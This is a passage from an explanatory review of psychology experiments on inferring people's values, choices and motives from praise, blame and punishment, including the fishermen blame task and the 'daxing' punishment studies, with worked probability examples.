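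Mental load probably accounts for part of the mismatch, but the experiments don't vary it, and Davis and colleagues acknowledge that the differences in fit were fairly small and could have other causes. If observers do rely on total length in everyday life, they will predictably misjudge people's values, thinking too well of those who do favours in the course of a long commute and too little of those who live next door to the office and go out of their way.

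### From the path to the employee's values

Evaluators said how much praise the employee deserved, and observers said which path the employee had taken. Neither group was asked how much the employee cared about the co-worker. The link between the path and that care comes from the model.

In the weaker illustration, "high" praise gave a probability of 0.73 that the employee made a detour of 12 instead of 6. If the employee never puts in more effort than the coffee is worth to them, the observer can be sure that it is worth more than 6 units, and at least 73% sure that it is worth more than 12. The second figure is a minimum because an employee who made the smaller detour might have been willing to make the larger one.

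The praise judgments do not show whether evaluators infer how much the employee cares, because the judgments could also come from evaluators who simply think that a sacrifice deserves thanks. When the employee knew in advance how large the sacrifice would be, both explanations predict the same praise, since a larger sacrifice is also better evidence of caring.

Praising inferred regard and praising sacrifice lead to different judgments when the burden is unexpected. Suppose two employees take the same small detour, and an accident traps one of them in traffic for an hour. The delay reveals nothing about how much that employee values the co-worker, because the employee didn't expect it and couldn't escape it. Evaluators should praise the two equally if they are praising inferred regard, but should praise the delayed employee more if they are praising sacrifice. The coffee maps can't test this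 difference because the employees presumably know their way to work and expect the effort involved. A simpler addition would be to ask observers directly how much the employee cares about the co-worker and check whether their answers vary with the extra effort.

Work on bonuses suggests that people look beyond the effort itself. In *People reward others based on their willingness to exert effort*, Xiang, Landy and colleagues used materials from earlier research on responsibility to study how people reward collaborators. They conclude that people reward the willingness to make an effort. Willingness is closer to a value than effort is, though someone may be willing to work hard for many reasons besides concern for a colleague.

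### When more effort earns less praise

The model assumes that more effort always brings more praise. Davis and colleagues found no evidence against this in the coffee task, but they describe circumstances in which it could fail. If a co-worker keeps doing extravagant favours, the recipient may suspect an ulterior motive, dislike the attention, or worry about having to return the favours. Since praise encourages people to carry on, a recipient who wants the favours to stop has a reason to withhold it.

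An ulterior motive weakens the link between cost and care. Whoever crosses town for a coffee must want something that the trip will bring, but it might be a recommendation or a date. For an illustration, suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that the employee cares about the co-worker or doesn't, and separately gives a probability of 0.2 that the employee has something to gain. An employee with either motive makes a long detour with probability 0.9, and one with neither makes it with probability 0.05. The observer's belief that the employee cares then depends on what else they learn:

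| What the observer knows | Probability that the employee cares |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 |
| The employee made a long detour | 0.80 |
| The employee made a long detour and had nothing to gain | 0.95 |
| The employee made a long detour and had something to gain | 0.50 |

In the last case, the detour is not evidence of caring, because the employee would have been just as likely to make it for selfish reasons. The employee may still care about the co-worker, so a cynical observer would be wrong to treat the selfish motive as proof of indifference.

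If suspicion reduces praise for extreme effort, praise also becomes harder to interpret. Suppose a small detour deserves praise of 0.2 on the scale from 0 to 1, a generous one 0.9, and an excessive one only 0.5. With the same bell curves and equal priors, "low" praise implies a probability of 0.62 for the small detour, 0.32 for the excessive one and 0.06 for the generous one. An observer who assumes that praise always rises with effort would conclude that the employee made little effort and overlook the 0.32 probability that the employee did far too much.

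Obligation can reduce praise too. According to *Praise is for actions that are neither expected nor required* (Anderson and colleagues, 2024), people reserve praise for acts that go beyond what others expect or demand. An assistant whose job includes fetching coffee may get little praise for a long trip, while a senior manager may get a lot for a short one. A favour can also become expected through repetition, so that the tenth coffee gets less praise than the first even though it takes the same effort. An observer who doesn't know about the job or the habit will underestimate the effort.

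In the experiments, participants knew each employee's possible routes and how much effort every square took. *When giving more makes you look worse* points out that people often lack this kind of information in real life, including how hard it would have been for someone to help. A co-worker who finds a coffee on the desk may not know whether getting it took a detour. The co-worker's praise then reflects a guess about the effort, and an observer who treats it as an accurate measure will be too sure of what the employee did.

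## Blame in a failed group: the fishermen experiments

In the coffee task, the co-worker always depended on one employee, so only the effort varied. When a group fails, one person's mistake may make no difference because someone else also made one, and a sensible choice can turn out badly because a colleague made the same choice. Allen, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2015), in *Go fishing! Responsibility judgments when cooperation breaks down*, designed a task to study blame in such cases.

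Three fishermen live far apart and sell their fish in a village with one road. One morning, one to three fallen trees block it. Each man has a strength from 1 to 3, which is both the number of sacks of fish he can catch in a day and the number of trees he can clear. He has to spend the whole day either fishing or clearing trees. The men can't talk to each other, but they all know each man's strength and the number of trees. If the men who go to the road are strong enough together to clear it, the group sells all the fish that the others caught and splits the money equally. Otherwise nobody earns anything.

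Allen and colleagues asked people what a fisherman should do, and how much each man was to blame when the group did worse than it could have. Davis, Allen and Gerstenberg, in *Who went fishing?* (2021), added the observer's task, in which people hear who was blamed and work out what happened. Davis and colleagues combined the three tasks in 2025 as Experiments 3a, 3b and 3c. This later paper mostly re-analyses answers reported in the earlier two, so the agreement between the papers is not a replication.

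### What each man should do

To blame a fisherman for choosing wrongly, an evaluator needs some idea of what he should have chosen. Suppose two trees block the road, and fishermen A, B and C have strengths of 2, 3 and 2. Any one of the fishermen could clear the road alone. The best plan is for A or C to clear it while the other two fish, which lets the group sell five sacks. If B clears it, the group sells only four.

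The researchers compared two models of how a fisherman decides what to do. In the heuristic model, he lists the best plans and picks one at random. A and C each clear the road in one of the two best plans, so each goes to the trees with probability 0.5. B fishes in both plans, so he always fishes.

In the recursive model, each man thinks about what the others will do, and the level k is the number of steps of reasoning he takes. At level 0 he chooses at random. At level 1 he assumes the others choose at random, and at level 2 he assumes they reason at level 1. At each level he follows the softmax rule, with the expected number of sacks sold as the utility. The parameter β, which is 1/τ, controls the randomness.

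At level 1, B expects the group to sell 3.25 sacks if he fishes and 2 if he clears the road, so he leans strongly towards fishing. A expects 2.75 sacks if he fishes and 2.5 if he clears, so he is nearly indifferent. But a man who thinks one step further realises that B will probably fish, so one of the weaker men needs to clear the road. The model fit people's answers best at level 3 with β = 1.3. With these values, the published predictions for the probability of clearing are 0.75 each for A and C and 0.01 for B.

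In Experiment 3a, 50 people each saw 27 of the 54 possible scenarios and used a slider to say what one fisherman should do. In Allen and colleagues' analysis, both models' predictions correlated strongly with people's average answers (0.93 for the recursive model and 0.91 for the heuristic). Davis and colleagues found that the recursive model fitted 26 individuals better and the heuristic fitted 24 better. The table gives the probability of clearing the road in four scenarios that are more informative than the overall fit.

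| Trees | Strength of the man judged | Strengths of the others | People | Recursive model | Heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 and 3 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 and 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 and 3 | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

In the first row, the strongest man can clear the road alone, or the other two can clear it together. Both plans earn three sacks, so the heuristic rates them equally. But if the strongest man fishes, the group earns nothing unless both of the others go to the road. People saw that it was safer for the strongest man to go, and only the recursive model explains this.

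The second row has a single best plan, in which the two weak men clear the road and the strong man fishes. People expected everyone to follow it. The recursive model gave that outcome a much lower probability because it allowed for the strong man going to the road himself. This underestimate was the model's largest error.

The last two rows describe the same problem, since a man of strength 2 can clear either one tree or two. Each model therefore gives the same answer for both rows, but people were much more inclined to send him when there were two trees. They may have been matching each man's strength to the size of the job, which neither model allows for.

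### How much each man is to blame

The blame model has the two components described earlier, what the act reveals about the agent and the act's causal role. Davis and colleagues call them rationality and pivotality:

blame = β₁ × (1 − P(act)) + β₂ × 1 ÷ (N + 1)

P(act) comes from the recursive model, so a fisherman gets more blame the clearer it was that he should have acted differently. N is the smallest number of other fishermen who would have had to act differently for a change in his act to produce the best outcome. His pivotality is 1 if he could have produced that outcome alone (N = 0), and 0.5 if one other fisherman would also have had to change (N = 1).

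Suppose A, B and C all go fishing with two trees on the road. A and C each have a pivotality of 1, because the group would have sold five sacks if either one had gone to the trees instead. B's pivotality is 0, because he fishes in every best plan, so sending him to the trees could not have produced the best outcome, whatever the others did. In this model B bears almost no blame, even though he is the strongest man and could have saved the group from earning nothing.

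The table uses the weights that Davis and colleagues fitted to people's judgments, rescaled here to 0.63 for irrationality and 0.37 for pivotality so that blame runs from 0 to 1.

| Fisherman | Strength | Irrationality of fishing | Pivotality | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.84 |
| B | 3 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| C | 2 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.84 |

People largely agreed, blaming each of the weaker men about half a standard deviation more than the average fisherman in the experiment and the strongest man about 0.7 standard deviations less. If B had gone to the trees while A and C fished, the pivotality of A and C would have fallen to 0.5, because B would have had to go back to fishing before either of them could complete a best plan.

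In Experiment 3b, 59 evaluators each judged all three fishermen in 20 to 23 of 60 scenarios in which the group fell short of its best outcome. The full model's correlation with average blame was 0.83, compared with 0.77 for rationality alone and 0.73 for pivotality alone. The full model was also the best fit for 36 of the 59 evaluators, each of the simpler models for 10, and a baseline that ignores the scenario for the other three. Allen and colleagues had reached a similar mixture of rationality and pivotality, with a weight of 0.6 on rationality.

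One pair of scenarios shows how blame depends on pivotality, meaning whether a person's choice alone decided the result. Three trees block the road, and the men have strengths of 1, 1 and 2, so the group earns money only if the strongest man and at least one other clear the road. The strongest man goes fishing in both scenarios, which is equally unreasonable each time. People blamed him 0.76 standard deviations more than average when both of the others also fished, and 1.04 more when one of them went to the trees, which made the strongest man's choice pivotal.

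### Failures that earn something

The blame model makes a more serious error when all three men are equally strong. Suppose each has a strength of 2 and there are two trees. If all three fish, they earn nothing. If two go to the trees, one of them wastes his day, but the group still sells two of a possible four sacks. The model gives the two men at the trees more blame (0.51 standard deviations above average) than the men who all went fishing (0.15). People instead blamed the men who all fished more (about 0.51 standard deviations above average) and the two who went to the trees slightly less than average. The same reversal appears when the men all have a strength of 1 or all have a strength of 3.

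The model goes wrong because its pivotality component measures only how close the group was to the best outcome. It treats missing that outcome by one sack the same as going home with nothing. Allen and colleagues tried an alternative that measures how close the group was to earning anything at all. Across all their scenarios, this alternative correlated with people's blame at only 0.39, compared with 0.82 for the original measure. But in the scenarios where the group earned nothing, the alternative correlated at 0.70 and the original at 0.66. People seem to care about both, so a better model would probably include the size of the loss.

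The researchers also changed their measure of pivotality between papers. In an example from Allen and colleagues, there are three trees to clear, and A (strength 2) goes to the road while B (strength 1) and C (strength 3) fish. The smallest change that would have produced the best outcome is for B to join A. Allen and colleagues therefore give B a pivotality of 1 and the other two 0, because A and C already did what this plan required. But C could also have cleared the road alone while A fished, which would have earned just as much. The predictions in the 2025 paper allow for this and give A and C a pivotality of 0.5. The change helps, since people blamed C the most, at 0.67 standard deviations above average. They blamed B less than average (−0.31), although only he could have produced the best outcome by changing his own choice. People apparently expected C to clear the road because he could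 do it alone.

### From blame back to what happened

In Experiment 3c, 50 observers saw 36 scenarios with one to three facts missing, such as a fisherman's strength, what he did or the number of trees. They learned whether each fisherman had received low, medium or high blame, and chose the missing facts from menus. The instructions said that the fishermen had not blamed each other, but didn't say who had blamed them.

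The model of the observer works as it did for praise, except that the bell curves have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the likelihood of each possible situation is the product of the likelihoods for the three men. The model rules out any situation in which the group would have done as well as possible, because then nobody would deserve blame.

Suppose the observer knows that there were two trees, that A and C have a strength of 2, and that all three men fished. B's strength is missing. A and C received high blame, and B received low blame. With the rescaled weights and equal priors, the calculation gives:

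| B's possible strength | Predicted blame for A and C | Predicted blame for B | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.62 |

The observer can be almost certain that B's strength isn't 2, because B would then have been as much to blame as the others. B's low blame could mean either that he was too weak to clear the road alone or that he was so strong that sending him there would have wasted the best catch. B's label alone barely distinguishes these explanations, giving probabilities of 0.45 for a strength of 1 and 0.48 for a strength of 3. The high blame for A and C favours 3, because it was clearer that one of them should go if B was the best fisherman.

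Some other missing facts are easier to recover from the same labels, and some are harder. If the observer knows that B's strength is 3 but not what he did, the probability that he fished is 0.99, since he would have been blamed a good deal for going to the trees. If the number of trees is missing instead, the observer can rule out three, because with three trees B should have cleared the road. But one tree and two trees are equally likely, since the model predicts the same blame for both.

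In 2021, Davis, Allen and Gerstenberg reported that the combined model's predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the share of people who chose each answer, compared with 0.84 for rationality alone and 0.64 for pivotality alone. The best combined model put 0.9 of its weight on rationality, and after a penalty for its extra parameter it was practically tied with the rationality-only model. In the 2025 analysis, Davis and colleagues kept the weights from people's blame judgments, and the full model predicted the inferences better than rationality or pivotality alone.

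The correlations describe averages, and individual answers varied widely. The fit scores published in 2021 imply that the combined model gave people's answers an average probability of about 0.44 (using the geometric mean), compared with 0.41 for random guessing. The later model has a similar limit because it turns the posterior into choices with another softmax rule, and the fitted value makes those choices very noisy. Even when the posterior puts all its probability on one of three options, the model predicts that only 62% of people will choose it. The experiment therefore supports a claim about which answers are more popular, but it is much weaker evidence about how reliably any one observer reaches them.

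### When the two components disagree

In some scenarios, rationality and pivotality imply different answers. In one, all three men went to the trees. The two men of strength 2 received high blame, and the man of strength 1 received low blame. Observers had to say how many trees there were.

If there was one tree, the weakest man could have cleared it, and the other two should obviously have fished. But neither of them could have produced the best outcome alone, because the other would still have wasted his day. If there were three trees, clearing the road took the man of strength 1 and one man of strength 2. Both stronger men then had good reason to go, but either could have produced the best outcome by fishing instead. High blame therefore suggests one tree to an observer who thinks about rationality and three trees to one who thinks about pivotality. Most people chose one tree, consistent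 with thinking about rationality.

In another scenario with three trees, a man of strength 1 went to the road and a man of strength 3 fished. A man of unknown strength also fished, and he received high blame. If his strength was 2, he could have completed a best plan by joining the man at the road, but he could reasonably leave the job to the strongest man. If his strength was 3, he had less excuse for fishing. People again favoured 3, as rationality predicts.

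People considered pivotality when they gave blame, but seemed to rely on it less when they interpreted blame. Davis and colleagues suggested in 2021 that pivotality is hard to work out when facts are missing, because the observer has to imagine several situations and work out what would have happened in each if a man had acted differently. The observer can judge whether his choice was sensible without knowing what the others did. Observers also seemed to simplify the calculation in the coffee task. But nobody varied the mental load directly here either, and the later finding that the full model fits best suggests that observers didn't ignore pivotality entirely.

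An observer who ignores pivotality will be unfair to people who were merely unlucky. A man can reasonably expect a colleague to go to the road, turn out to be wrong, and get blamed because his own choice ended up mattering. The observer will take that blame as evidence that he chose foolishly.

Some of the models' errors in Experiment 3c probably arise because, as in Experiment 3b, the models ignore the size of the loss. In one scenario, three men went to clear three trees. The strongest could have cleared them alone, and the other two, whose strengths were not given, received medium blame. Observers mostly decided that both had a strength of 2, but under the models a strength of 1 was just as plausible. In another scenario, observers had to infer the strength of a man who had gone to the trees. A strength of 2 was most likely according to both observers and the rationality model, but observers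 thought 1 more likely than 3, while the model gave 1 and 3 equal probability. Davis and colleagues' explanation is that people would have expected harsher blame for wasting three sacks of fish than for wasting one.

### Adding or multiplying

The model adds its two components, so a foolish act gets some blame even if it had no effect on the outcome. Davis and colleagues acknowledge that this can't be right in general, because people don't hold someone responsible for a result that had nothing to do with their act. They mention an alternative by Petrocelli and colleagues, which multiplies how easily the person could have acted differently by how likely that was to change the result. The product is the force of the "if only" thought, so the thought has no force if either factor is zero.

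Whether evaluators add or multiply the components affects what an observer can infer from their blame. Suppose a man's act was either clearly wrong or clearly right, and either fully pivotal or not pivotal at all, with all four combinations equally likely. If evaluators add the components with the weights used above, high blame raises the probability that he acted wrongly to 0.93, but the probability that his act was pivotal only to 0.70. If they multiply them, both probabilities rise to 0.99. Observers who think evaluators multiply should therefore draw much firmer conclusions about the man's causal role. Experiment 3 can't show which rule evaluators use, because it included nobody whose act was irrelevant to the outcome.

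### Who was left out

The researchers recruited 90 observers for Experiment 3c and excluded 40 who failed at least one of two attention checks, leaving 50. In each check, observers read all the facts about a scenario and had to say how many sacks the group would sell. The researchers had preregistered this exclusion rule. They ran the study on Amazon's Mechanical Turk in January 2021, when automated accounts were a known problem there.

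Removing the 40 improved the data if most were bots or people clicking at random. But the checks also required some arithmetic and a firm grasp of the rules, so they may have removed attentive people who found the game confusing. In that case, the people who remained were unusually good at this kind of reasoning, and the average observer would do worse. Experiment 3b also screened its evaluators, admitting only those who could say what a fisherman should do in at least six of seven practice scenarios. These exclusions are reasonable for testing whether people who understand a situation can reason backwards from blame, but they make it hard to say how common the ability is.

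### Not caring or not thinking

Heavy blame suggests that a fisherman did something he shouldn't have, but it reveals little about what he values. Davis and colleagues note that a man who chooses badly may not care about the result, or may not have thought hard enough about it. He deserves blame in either case, so an observer can't tell from the blame which explanation is right.

The recursive model can't distinguish them either. In the softmax rule, β multiplies the number of sacks the group expects to sell. Suppose one option is worth two more sacks than the other. With β = 1.3, a man who cares fully about the group's income picks the better option with probability 0.93. A man who cares half as much multiplies every reward by 0.5 and picks it with probability 0.79. A man who cares fully but chooses more carelessly, with β = 0.65, also picks it with probability 0.79. If these last two men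 make the same assumptions about the others, their choice probabilities match in every scenario, so an observer couldn't tell them apart from any number of their choices or other people's judgments of them.

A third man might care and think carefully, but misjudge his colleagues. If he expects them to reason as far ahead as he does, he may leave the work on the road to a colleague who never considers doing it. An evaluator who assumes that everyone reasons to the same depth will blame the third man for irrationality, although his mistake was a false belief about someone else.

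Every man earns a third of whatever the group sells, so fishing isn't selfish and clearing trees isn't a sacrifice. This equal split makes the task so uninformative about values. In many real groups, people can gain by leaving the work to others. *Punishment in the public goods game is evaluated negatively* describes two motives for failing to cooperate in such groups, fear and greed. Fearful people hold back because they expect the others to hold back and don't want to be exploited, while greedy people expect the others to contribute and want to profit from it. The paper cites earlier research that found people judge fear less harshly. If that holds generally, harsh blame for holding back would be some evidence of greed, provided the evaluator knew what the person had expected.

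Allen and colleagues proposed follow-up studies that would bring such motives into the fishing village. In one, each man could divide his day between the two jobs and keep half of what he caught. In another, some of the men would have goals of their own, such as feeding a very large family. A man who cleared the road would then give up part of his own income, and leaving the job to a colleague would reveal something about how he weighed the others' earnings against his own. Observers would also need to see a few easy scenarios where the right choice was obvious. If a man chose well whenever his interests matched the group's, and badly only when he stood to gain, he could not easily excuse his bad choices as miscalculations.

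## Punishment: inferring the wrong and the punisher's motives together

Observers of the fishermen knew the village's rules and had no reason to think that whoever assigned the blame had a stake in it. People who observe punishment often know less. A traveller who sees a guard fine someone may not know whether the act was wrong, or whether the guard is fair, spiteful or hoping to keep the money. The fine is evidence about both the act and the guard, and what the traveller can infer about one depends on what they believe about the other.

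In *What people learn from punishment*, Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025) give the example of the campus protests of spring 2024. When university leaders suspended protesting students, some observers concluded that the protests had violated campus norms and that the leaders had responded fairly. Others concluded that the leaders were biased against the students' position, and did not infer that the protests had violated any norm. Observers were just as divided over leaders who chose not to punish.

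Earlier research found evidence for both reactions. The four experiments in *Crime Because Punishment*, with 890 people in total, suggest that people treat punishment as a signal of harm. UCLA Anderson Review describes an experiment in which 270 adults imagined an alien world where the inhabitants "blick" and "gomp", and reports that people think an act is more harmful if it leads to punishment. Laws can have a similar effect. *Breaking the law makes people seem less moral* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026) describes research in which people who learned that an act was illegal thought it more wrong and thought less of the person who did it.

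But punishment doesn't always persuade. Radkani and Saxe (2023), in an earlier paper also called *What people learn from punishment*, cite research from the early 2000s on young adults and illegal music sharing. The more severe the sanction was, the more unethical sharing seemed to those who had never done it, and the less unethical it seemed to those who had.

### What an authority weighs

In the 2025 model, the observer imagines an authority, who is the evaluator, deciding whether and how harshly to punish an agent. With the symbols slightly simplified, the utility of each response is:

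U(response) = b × U_agent + α₀ × j × U_justice + α₁ × s × U_self

U_agent is the effect on the agent, which is zero if the authority does nothing and more negative for harsher punishments. U_justice measures how well the response fits the act, and U_self is what the authority gains or loses from the response. The weights b, j and s represent the authority's motives. The bias b runs from −0.5, for an authority who wants to hurt the agent, to 0.5, for one who wants to protect them. The justice motive j and the selfishness s each run from 0 to 1, and α₀ and α₁ are constants.

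To calculate U_justice, the model first compares the punishment with the act:

harshness = η_t × harm to the agent − η_w × wrongness + h₀

The slopes η_t and η_w come from participants' ratings of how harsh each response was, and h₀ is a constant. (The published formula has a plus sign before the wrongness term, so its fitted slope must be negative.) A harshness of zero means that the punishment is proportionate, a negative value that it is too lenient, and a positive value that it is too harsh. Then:

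U_justice = harshness, if the response is too lenient

U_justice = −γ × harshness, if the response is too harsh

U_justice is therefore highest when the punishment fits the act, and γ sets how much an excess matters compared with a shortfall. Wrongness enters the model only through U_justice, so an authority with no justice motive would respond the same way to any act, and an observer could learn nothing about the act from the punishment.

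The authority chooses by the softmax rule, and the observer reverses the choice with Bayes' rule:

P(wrongness, j, b, s | response) ∝ P(response | wrongness, j, b, s) × P(wrongness, j, b, s)

The observer must infer four unknowns from one response. Many combinations would explain the response equally well, so the observer mostly changes the beliefs that were least certain beforehand.

### One punishment, two conclusions

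For an illustration, suppose an act is either seriously wrong (wrongness 1) or harmless (wrongness 0). Doing nothing causes no harm to the agent, mild punishment causes 0.5 units and harsh punishment causes 1. Harshness is harm minus wrongness, and γ is 0.6. A just authority puts a weight of 3 on U_justice and ignores everything else. A biased authority ignores justice and gains 1.6 units of utility for each unit of harm. With τ = 1, they respond with these probabilities:

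| Authority and act | Does nothing | Punishes mildly | Punishes harshly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just authority, wrong act | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.79 |
| Just authority, harmless act | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Biased authority, either act | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.61 |

To keep the arithmetic simple, round the last column to 0.8, 0.1 and 0.6. Two observers see a harsh punishment, and both start out thinking that the authority is equally likely to be just or biased. One is 90% sure that the act was wrong. For this observer, a just authority would punish harshly with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73, so Bayes' rule gives

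P(just | harsh punishment) = (0.5 × 0.73) ÷ (0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.55

The other observer is 90% sure the act was harmless, so expects a just authority to punish it harshly with probability only 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17. The same calculation gives 0.22. The observers now disagree about the authority, although they agreed beforehand and saw the same punishment.

Their beliefs about the act move in the same direction. The first observer's probability that it was wrong rises from 0.90 to 0.95, and the second's from 0.10 to 0.18. An observer with no opinion about the act would learn more than either of them, provided they trusted the authority. Starting at 0.5, they would move to 0.84 if they were 90% sure that the authority was just, but only to 0.53 if they were 90% sure that it was biased.

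The model assumes that the authority always knows how wrong the act was, so it cannot represent an honest mistake. An observer who thinks the protests were harmless can explain the suspensions by bias, selfishness, indifference to justice or chance, but not by a fair-minded leader's sincere belief that the protests were dangerous. Adding the authority's beliefs to the model would allow this explanation, and observers who used it would lose less trust in the authority.

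### Learning whether daxing is wrong

Opinions about real offences and authorities are hard to control, so Radkani and colleagues invented six societies. In one, Paji catches Tudo "daxing" and can take away all, half or none of Tudo's "jats". Participants rated how wrong daxing was and how just, biased and selfish Paji was, first before learning what Paji did and then again for each of the three possible responses.

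In Study 1, 358 adults read all six stories, each with different background information. One story described the authority as caring about justice, and another as not particularly caring about it. Three others described the act, one as wrong, one as somewhat wrong and one as not wrong. The sixth gave no information about either.

On average, participants rated an act 0.65 points more wrong on a seven-point scale if the authority punished it than if the authority did nothing. When they knew only that the authority cared about justice, the difference was 1.28 points, and harsh punishment had a larger effect than mild punishment. When they knew only that the authority didn't particularly care about justice, the difference was 0.59 points smaller, or about 0.7 points. Radkani and colleagues conclude that punishment failed to communicate wrongness in this case, but distrust seems to have cut the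 effect only nearly in half.

The next table shows how punishment changed ratings of how much the authority cared about justice. The figures in the last two rows are the figures for wrong acts plus the reported differences between conditions.

| Description of the act | Punishing rather than doing nothing | Punishing harshly rather than mildly |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | +2.2 | +0.5 |
| Somewhat wrong | +1.0 | 0.0 |
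| Not wrong | −1.5 | −0.2 |

Punishment therefore improved the authority's reputation for justice only if the act seemed to deserve it. Participants thought an authority who ignored a wrong act was biased in the agent's favour, and one who punished a harmless act was biased against the agent.

The researchers tested the model by fitting it to five of the stories and predicting ratings for the sixth. The predictions correlated with participants' final ratings at 0.99 for wrongness, 0.90 for justice, 0.96 for bias and 0.63 for selfishness. But final ratings partly reflect what participants learned from the stories at the start. Predicting how much the ratings changed is a stricter test, and the correlations there were 0.93 for wrongness, 0.76 for justice, 0.96 for bias and 0.32 for selfishness. The model did badly on selfishness, probably because the authority had nothing to gain or lose in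 this study, so there was little to infer.

Each participant considered all three responses to the same act, one after another. This may have encouraged them to compare the responses, as observers did when they saw two coffee routes side by side. Their inferences may therefore look more orderly than they would be after a single real punishment.

### Allies, competitors and costs

In Study 2, 535 people read stories in which the authority was an ally of the agent, a competitor or neither. Participants learned more about how wrong the act was when an ally punished the agent or a competitor let the agent off. An ally would rather spare the agent, so if an ally punishes, the act must have been bad enough to outweigh that wish. The effect of the relationship was clear when the story gave no information about the act or the authority's sense of justice, but only marginal when it described the authority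 as just.

Rebecca Saxe, one of the researchers, draws on the model in MIT's *Learning from punishment* (2025) to advise punishers to make it as clear as they can that they care about the agent's long-term good and that the punishment is proportionate. She adds that this may not be enough if observers firmly believe otherwise.

In Study 3, 361 people read about punishments that hurt the authority's interests, served them, or did neither. The more a choice went against the authority's interests, the less selfish the authority seemed. Participants already had strong views about the act in these stories, and the effect on the authority's interests didn't measurably change what they inferred about the act.

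Radkani and colleagues then used the model fitted to Study 1 to predict the results of the new studies, without refitting it. They compared its predictions with those of ordinary regressions, also fitted to Study 1. One set of regressions predicted each change in belief from the harm to the agent, and another also used the consequences for the authority. The table gives the correlations between these predictions and people's changes in belief, averaged over the conditions of the two studies.

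| What participants inferred | Inverse planning model | Regression on harm | Regression on harm and the authority's own costs or benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness of the act | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Justice motive | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Bias | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Selfishness | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.49 |

The model's success in predicting new participants' judgments in new situations is impressive, since the stories introduced alliances and costs that it had never been fitted to. But the regressions it was compared with are weak alternatives. Even the richer versions added only participants' prior belief about the quality being predicted. A regression for the justice motive, for instance, could use people's earlier view of the authority's justice but not their view of the act. It could not represent the main finding, that the same punishment makes an authority look fairer after a wrong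 act and less fair after a harmless one. The comparison is good evidence that people combine these beliefs, but weaker evidence that they combine them by Bayes' rule.

The model also missed two effects in Study 3. Participants thought that authorities who acted against their own interest cared more about justice, even apart from how well the punishment fitted the act. They also thought that authorities who responded unjustly were more selfish, even when selfishness didn't explain the response. The model treats selfishness and the justice motive as separate weights, but participants may have seen them as linked and taken evidence of one as evidence against the other. A fixed list of independent weights seems too simple to explain these effects, or the finding that observers expect caring people to know each other's tastes.

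All the participants were English-speaking adults in the United States, and they may have applied American assumptions about authorities to these imaginary societies. Motives for punishing differ between people and perhaps between cultures. *Punishing to Communicate or Retaliate?* (Mutaf and Molnar, 2026) studied 213 Americans and 207 Turks and found that people with stronger honour values were less motivated to send a message by punishing and more motivated to retaliate. An observer who expects retaliation should learn less about the act from a punishment, but nobody has yet run the daxing experiments outside the United States.

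### Shared punishments in divided societies

Authorities often hope that repeated punishment will bring people to agree about what is wrong. For Study 4, Radkani and colleagues recruited three groups of 52 to 57 people. One group read that daxing was harmful and wrong, and another read that it was harmless. A third group knew nothing about daxing but believed that the authority cared about justice. All three groups then read that the authority had harshly punished a different person for daxing on each of four days.

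The researchers compared the groups in pairs, treating each pair as a divided society, though the participants never met. When one group thought daxing was wrong and the other trusted the authority, both ended up thinking that daxing was wrong and the authority was just. Their average ratings differed by only 0.05 points on wrongness and 0.31 on justice. When one group thought daxing was wrong and the other thought it harmless, they still differed by 2.0 points on wrongness after the four punishments. Both had started out unsure about the authority, but they now differed by 1.7 points on how just it was.

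This is rational polarization, in which people update sensibly on the same evidence and still end up further apart. Saxe points out that people tend to explain disagreement by assuming the other side has different evidence or is crazy. Study 4 gives good reason to doubt that explanation, because its participants had the same evidence about the punishments and, if the model is right, reasoned about it the same way.

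It is less clear how long the disagreement would last. In the earlier calculation, the observers' beliefs would develop as follows if the authority kept punishing harshly and each punishment counted as independent evidence:

| Number of punishments | First observer: authority is just | Second observer: authority is just | First observer: act is wrong | Second observer: act is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
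| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.95 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.97 | 0.32 |
| 20 | almost 1 | 0.97 | almost 1 | 0.97 |

The observers' beliefs diverge and then converge because a just authority is more likely to punish a wrong act harshly than a biased one is. If a biased authority also punished harshly with probability 0.8, the punishments would not help observers distinguish the two explanations. The first observer's confidence that the authority is just would settle at 0.47 and the second's at 0.09, however many punishments they saw. Repeated punishments may also not be independent evidence, since an authority who is wrong about daxing once will probably be wrong about it again. Four punishments are too few to show whether the disagreement in Study 4 would have lasted.

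In Study 1, Radkani and colleagues also measured participants' right-wing authoritarianism, using a scale of deference to authority and a wish to see norm-breakers punished. Before any punishment, people who scored higher tended to rate the act as more wrong and the authority as more just. These differences remained after a harsh punishment of a somewhat wrong act. They persisted or grew in simulations of four more punishments, but the researchers didn't test this with real participants.

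None of the punishments in Study 4 made anyone more convinced that daxing was acceptable. Radkani and colleagues say that to predict such a backlash, the model would have to include observers who think an authority may benefit from suppressing morally right acts. The young people who shared music may have thought this about record companies.

When the punishers themselves are polarized, punishment can also fail to encourage better behavior, because it may be equally likely whatever people do. *Divided We Act* (Dimant, Gelfand and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 2,400 Americans in which participants divided money between politically opposed recipients and partisan evaluators could punish the public divisions. Participants divided the money less fairly when the evaluators were more polarized, because they correctly expected to be punished even if they were fair.

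### When observers approve of what the agent did

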